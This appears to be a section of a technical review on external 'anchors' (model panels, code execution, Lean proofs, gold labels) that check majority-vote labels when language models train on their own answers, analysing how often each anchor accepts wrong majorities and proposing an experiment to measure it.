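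The answer key may also be wrong. Zhou and Lin warn that trusted references can be incomplete, incorrect or manipulated. In the GPQA result, counting the two right answers that Liu's grader had rejected raises the accuracy of the unanimous answers from 76.9% to 84.6% and lowers the expected number of errors in 50 checks from 11.5 to 7.7.

As the labels get more accurate, a larger share of the disagreements in an audit come from errors in the answer key. Suppose unanimous answers are 99.5% right and the key is wrong on 2% of the problems. Out of 1,000 checks, about five disagreements would come from the model's errors and about 20 from the key's. A person can review 25 disagreements in an afternoon, and should do so before the trainer stops a run because of them.

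Reviewing only the disagreements between the model and the answer key won't find the mistakes they share. If another language model wrote the key and made the same mistake, or if a human author was misled by the same wording, the audit will count a wrong majority answer as correct. Finding these errors requires someone to solve some of the problems where the model and the key agree, without seeing either answer.

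## Which anchors err independently of the vote

Papers on external anchors report different measures (benchmark scores, error correlations, precision or running time), so their results are hard to compare. Every anchor that can accept or reject an answer can be tested the same way, by measuring f, the rate at which it accepts the majority answer when that answer is wrong. The calculation also needs h, the rate at which the anchor accepts the majority answer when that answer is right, and m, the share of problems on which the majority is right.

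The anchor accepts a right majority on a share mh of all problems and a wrong one on a share (1 − m)f. If the trainer keeps only the accepted labels, their accuracy is

mh / (mh + (1 − m)f)

Suppose the majority is right on 60% of the problems and the anchor accepts 80% of the right majorities:

| f | Accuracy of accepted labels | Problems without a label | False majorities accepted, per 1,000 problems |
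| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 60% | 20% | 320 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 200 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 40% | 120 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 48% | 40 |
| 0 | 100% | 52% | 0 |

With f at 0.8, the anchor accepts right and wrong majorities equally often, so it only makes the training set smaller. With f at 0.1, the labels are 92% accurate, but 480 of every 1,000 problems have no label. The majority was wrong on 360 of those, so dropping them does little harm, but on the other 120 the anchor rejected a right answer.

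Independence alone isn't enough. A coin toss errs independently of the vote, and it is useless because f and h are both 0.5. What the trainer needs is an h well above f, and shared errors narrow that gap. Take a second model that solves each problem once and accepts the majority answer if its own answer matches. If both sources of answers have accuracy a and error correlation ρ, and a second wrong answer matches the first with probability s, then

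f = (1 − a + ρa)·s

h = a + ρ(1 − a)

For a = 0.7 and s = 0.5, f is 0.15 when the errors are unrelated and about 0.33 when their correlation is 0.5. That correlation also raises h from 0.70 to 0.85, but the accuracy of the accepted labels still falls from 92% to 86%.

### Why overall accuracy hides f

A checker's overall accuracy, mh + (1 − m)(1 − f), combines two kinds of mistake, rejecting correct labels and accepting wrong ones. With m at 0.6, a strict checker with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1 and a lenient one with h = 1 and f = 0.4 are both right 84% of the time. However, 92% of the labels the strict checker accepts are correct, compared with only 79% for the lenient one.

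The Python checker that Liao and colleagues used correctly classified 73% of the samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But its precision and recall imply that only about 21% of those samples were correct, so a program that rejected every sample would have classified about 79% correctly.

Published error rates also need care, because they may not measure f, the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a language model checked 500 answers to MATH-500 problems. It accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones. Gupta and Joshi list this as 33.6% false positives, but that is a share of all 500 answers. At least 81 answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and f was at least 40%. A rule that compared the answers with the answer key accepted no wrong ones and rejected 52 right ones.

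The imbalance can be extreme when a model checks itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that answered questions about medical images, then judged their own answers. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong. At that odds ratio, a model that misjudged 2% of its right answers would accept about 53% of its wrong ones.

High label accuracy can hide a high f as well. Liu's results for the four-model panel give enough detail to work out both rates, if the panel's own most common answer counts as the majority and a unanimous panel counts as acceptance:

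| Benchmark | m | h | f | Accuracy of accepted labels | Problems without a label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 98.5% | 6.5% |
| MATH-500 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 99.5% | 15% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 92.5% | 47% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 70.2% | 52% |
| GPQA | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 76.9% | 87% |

On GSM8K, the panel was unanimous on about half of its wrong answers. Its labels were 98.5% accurate only because it made so few errors, some of which may be mistakes in the answer key. On GPQA, it was unanimous on only one in 20 of its wrong answers, but its labels were much less accurate because most of its answers were wrong. These rates describe how the panel judges its own majority. A trainer would need to know how often the panel accepts false majorities from the model being trained, which Liu did not report.

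### Checkers that resemble the solver

The best evidence on what raises f comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters solved problems from nine benchmarks and then judged one another's solutions. The paper measures usefulness by verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the solver's own accuracy. In the opening table, verifier gain would be 32 points when f is 0.1 and zero when f is 0.8.

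Models gained least from checking their own solutions, more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of models from other families. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues then compared models' solutions using numerical representations of the text. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong solutions, even when the models came from different families.

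Training for reasoning made self-checking worse. It raised f for a model's own solutions in both Qwen generations that Lu and colleagues compared, and it lowered the gain. A likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. An error that survives that check will often survive a second one by the same model. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

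These results support using an unrelated checker, with two reservations. First, Lu and colleagues counted all wrong solutions, including ones that would have lost the vote anyway, so f for false majorities could be considerably higher. Second, f can change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that had no access to reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Its f was therefore 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one, though this test took place outside reinforcement learning. In JURY-RL, f appears to have risen from about 0.17 to about a third, if its precision stayed constant.

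### Panel, self and gold labels compared

Liu ran the most direct comparison of training on labels from an outside panel, the model's own majority vote and the answer key. The panel was three other models (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B). Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model being trained, wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems. For each label source, Liu kept up to two solutions per problem whose answers matched the label and trained the model to imitate them. Liu then repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-7B and the same panel. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

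| Model | Source of the label | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | Own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | Panel | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | Gold | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B | Own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B | Panel | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B | Gold | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On the smaller model, the panel captured most of the gold-label gain on MATH-500, while the model's own majority captured little. On the larger model, the panel's advantage disappeared. Liu says the panel matched or beat the model's own majority on every benchmark at this size, but in the table it is half a point behind on MATH-500 and 0.6 behind on GPQA. On GPQA, which is far from the training problems, results differ little among the three sources at either size.

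Each figure comes from a single run. On GSM8K, the 7B model gained four points more from the panel than from the answer key, which suggests noise of about that size, since the panel can't have supplied better labels than the key. The panel's three-point lead on MATH-500 with the smaller model could easily be noise too.

Even if the lead is real, independence may not be the cause. All three panel members were larger than the 1.5B model, and two were specialized for mathematics, so their labels were probably just more accurate. Training on labels from the best panel member alone would help separate the two explanations. Liu also trained on one fixed set of solutions, so the trained model never voted on new labels, and the feedback that causes collapse could not develop.

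### Comparisons at equal cost

Few studies compare anchors using the same amount of computing. Liao and colleagues come close by comparing the Python check with a larger vote. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.0% on AIME 2024 with 16 checked samples per problem and 15.8% with 64 unchecked samples, although the unchecked run used two and a half times as many tokens and took more than twice as long to train. Raising the number of checked samples from 16 to 64 added only 0.8 points. On this test, checking was a better use of computing time than adding votes, though the gap between the methods is little more than one problem out of 30.

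Liu compared a panel of models with repeated sampling from one model, Qwen3-235B, at equal numbers of model calls. Two models answered every problem, and two more joined only if the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, the panel averaged 2.2 calls per problem and was right 95.6% of the time, against 91.8% for repeated sampling. On GPQA, it averaged 3.4 calls and was right 36.9% of the time, against 28.8%. But Liu counted a call to a large model the same as a call to a small one, and did not compare models trained on the answers.

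JURY-RL tested several anchors on the same data. Averaged over the three models, rephrased problems and the 72B judge both scored 35.5%, compared with 35.0% for plain voting and 37.1% for Lean proofs. The judge's precision and recall imply an f of about 0.32, if they were measured on the same majority answers as Lean's. Lean has a lower f (0.17) and a higher score, as the theory predicts, but the difference in scores is small for such noisy runs. The judge also added less time to a training step (80 seconds) than the proofs did (200 seconds).

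They also compared the two checkers at nearly the same running time. On MATH-500, Lean took 324 seconds and was 87.6% accurate, and the judge took 290 seconds and was 87.2% accurate. However, each checker's accuracy equals its recall, and its other scores are possible only if every answer tested was right. The comparison therefore measures h but not f.

### The anchors side by side

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) argues that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. The table applies that idea to each anchor. An anchor marked "votes" adds to or replaces the vote, and one marked "vetoes" can reject the winner.

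| Anchor | What it shares with the trained model | Known values of f | Coverage | Cost | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More samples | Everything | Near 1 for a systematic error | All problems | Grows with the number of samples | Votes |
| Rephrased problems | The model's parameters | Not measured | Problems with a usable rewrite | One rewrite per problem, twice the samples | Votes |
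| Model panel | Much training data, common conventions | 0.05 to 0.5 for the panel's own majority | 13% to 94% if unanimous | One answer from each extra model | Votes, or vetoes if it must be unanimous |
| Execution | Often the reading of the problem | About 0.2 per wrong sample | Computable answers | 61% more tokens with 64 samples | Adds weight to votes, or vetoes |
| Formal proof | Often the reading of the problem | About 0.17 early in training | 53% to 71% of problems in JURY-RL | Up to twice the training time on top | Vetoes |
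| Retrieved documents | Possibly the same web pages | Not measured | Questions with a relevant text | Search and reading | Changes votes, or vetoes |
| Gold labels | Possibly the author's misreading | Near 0 if the key and the matching are right | The labeled share | Human work per label | Supplies the answer |
| Held-out audit | Same as gold labels | Used to measure f | About 1% of problems or a few hundred | Human work, once | Measures |

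The entry for gold labels depends on the program that compares answers with the key. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that one such program rejected 50% of correct answers that differed from the key only in spacing, and accepted 16% of numbers that were off by one. Gupta and Joshi explain that the second error affected answers of 10,000 or more. A trainer can fix defects like these in the program, but can't fix a misconception that several models share.

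Formal proof has the lowest f measured on the majority answers of a model in training, partly because few such measurements exist. The values for panels and execution were measured on other kinds of wrong answers, so it is too early to rank the three by these numbers.

### Coverage or independence

Researchers disagree about whether a trainer should accept a higher f to label more problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, some recommend high precision, which means accepting few wrong answers even if many right ones are lost. Others recommend maximizing h − f, because in theory learning speed is proportional to it when errors are random.

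Two checkers with the same h − f can differ in how many problems they label and how often those labels are right. With m at 0.6, a strict checker with h = 0.4 and f = 0.1 labels 28% of the problems, and 86% of its labels are right. A lenient checker with h = 0.9 and f = 0.6 labels 78% of the problems, but only 69% of its labels are right. Gupta and Joshi report a programming experiment that compared two checkers, both with h − f at 0.3. The model scored 16.0% when the checker mostly rejected right programs, 14.6% when it mostly accepted wrong ones, and 20.8% with a clean checker. That slightly favours strictness, even though the errors were random. Strictness should matter more when the checker shares the model's errors.

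Other results favour coverage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, having a small model recheck every answer that a rule had rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points. Liao and colleagues found that giving checked samples extra votes worked better than discarding all the others. Lost coverage is also uneven. One checker in the survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest. A strict anchor may therefore leave the trainer with labels mainly for problems the model can already solve.

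Some methods give up coverage on the wrong problems. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the model checks its leading answers only when the majority is weak, and the trainer skips the problem if none of them passes. Like the filter of Yan and colleagues, this method loses labels for doubtful problems but leaves f close to 1 for strong false majorities, the errors that training entrenches most.

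Chen and colleagues tried to increase coverage by letting Lean check the two or three most common answers instead of only the top one, but accuracy stayed at about 72% in all three versions. The majority was wrong while another sample was right on only 5% to 9% of the problems, so the extra checks could correct few errors. Groups of more than eight samples would contain rare right answers more often, which might have made the extra checks worthwhile.

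Each camp may be right about a different kind of training run. A short run mostly benefits from more problems to learn from, and wrong labels have little time to reinforce themselves. During a long run, the same false majorities can return on every pass, and the 320 in the opening table would do far more damage than the 40.

### Whether two anchors miss the same errors

Combining anchors could ease this trade-off, if they fail on different problems. Take two anchors that each have h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, with m still at 0.6:

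| Rule | h | f | Accuracy of accepted labels | Problems without a label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One anchor alone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 86% | 44% |
| Both must accept, unrelated errors | 0.64 | 0.04 | 96% | 60% |
| Both must accept, identical errors | 0.80 | 0.20 | 86% | 44% |
| Either may accept, unrelated errors | 0.96 | 0.36 | 80% | 28% |

A second anchor lets the trainer choose between cleaner labels and more labels if its errors are unrelated to the first anchor's, but the money spent on it is wasted if the two make identical errors.

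The errors probably overlap, because a panel member, a model that writes a Python check and a model that translates a problem into Lean all start from the same sentence. If its wording misleads language models in general, all three anchors may accept the resulting answer. Lu and colleagues also found that some subjects are hard to check whichever model checks them. Checking helped little on questions of general and scientific knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one, and helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles.

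Anchors can fail at different steps. A code interpreter catches a wrong sum that several models might share, and a current statute can correct a deadline that they all learned from old web pages. Pairing anchors with different weaknesses should help more than adding another of the same kind. The evidence on combining judges of the same kind is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which allowing for correlations between judges beat a majority vote on most benchmarks, and another in which combining judges closed at most 11% of the gap to fully independent voting. Neither study used the judges' verdicts in training, and the studies of panels, execution and proof don't report which false majorities each anchor would have let through.

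### An experiment that would settle it

The overlap question can be answered without training. One model could vote on 10,000 problems that have carefully checked gold labels, with the labels hidden. If the majority is right on 60% of them, there are 4,000 false majorities. Each anchor would then judge all 10,000 majority answers, which would give h and f for that anchor.

For each false majority, the anchors should also judge a rare wrong answer to the same problem. An anchor that accepts 5% of the rare wrong answers but 30% of the popular ones probably shares the model's mistakes, though the popular answers may just be more plausible. If the two rates match, the anchor's errors don't depend on whether a wrong answer won the vote. The same data would show whether anchors complement each other. If two anchors each accept 10% of the 4,000 false majorities, they will both accept about 40 of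 them when their errors are unrelated and 400 when their errors are identical.

Training runs could then separate coverage from label quality. The researchers know the gold labels, so they can build training sets to order:

| Training set | Right majorities | False majorities | Label accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 4,800 | 400, chosen at random | 92% |
| Strict, half the coverage | 2,400 | 200, chosen at random | 92% |
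| Lenient | 4,800 | 1,600, chosen at random | 75% |
| Strict, with shared errors | 4,800 | 400 that a real panel accepts | 92% |

All runs would have the same number of updates. If the half-coverage run finishes with better results than the lenient one, clean labels matter more than coverage, at least at these rates. If the run with shared errors finishes with worse results than the first run, f alone isn't enough to judge an anchor, because the false majorities that other models also accept do more harm than the rest. That could happen if those errors push the model's parameters in a common direction, which is the error coherence that Wilson and colleagues consider decisive.

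A last set of runs would use the real anchors, alone and in pairs, with the same total computing budget for sampling and checking. Human labels could count toward that budget at their market price. The runs should last well over 1,000 steps and include several random seeds, at least one model from outside the Qwen family, a random-reward control and test problems newer than the models. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the trained model's outputs at the start and end of training. Measuring them partway through as well could show whether f rises before accuracy falls.

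The main result should be how many of the original 4,000 false majorities become right, how many disappear without a right answer replacing them, and how many grow. Benchmark averages would be a poor substitute, since a model can improve on problems it already solved some of the time while its strongest errors remain unchanged.
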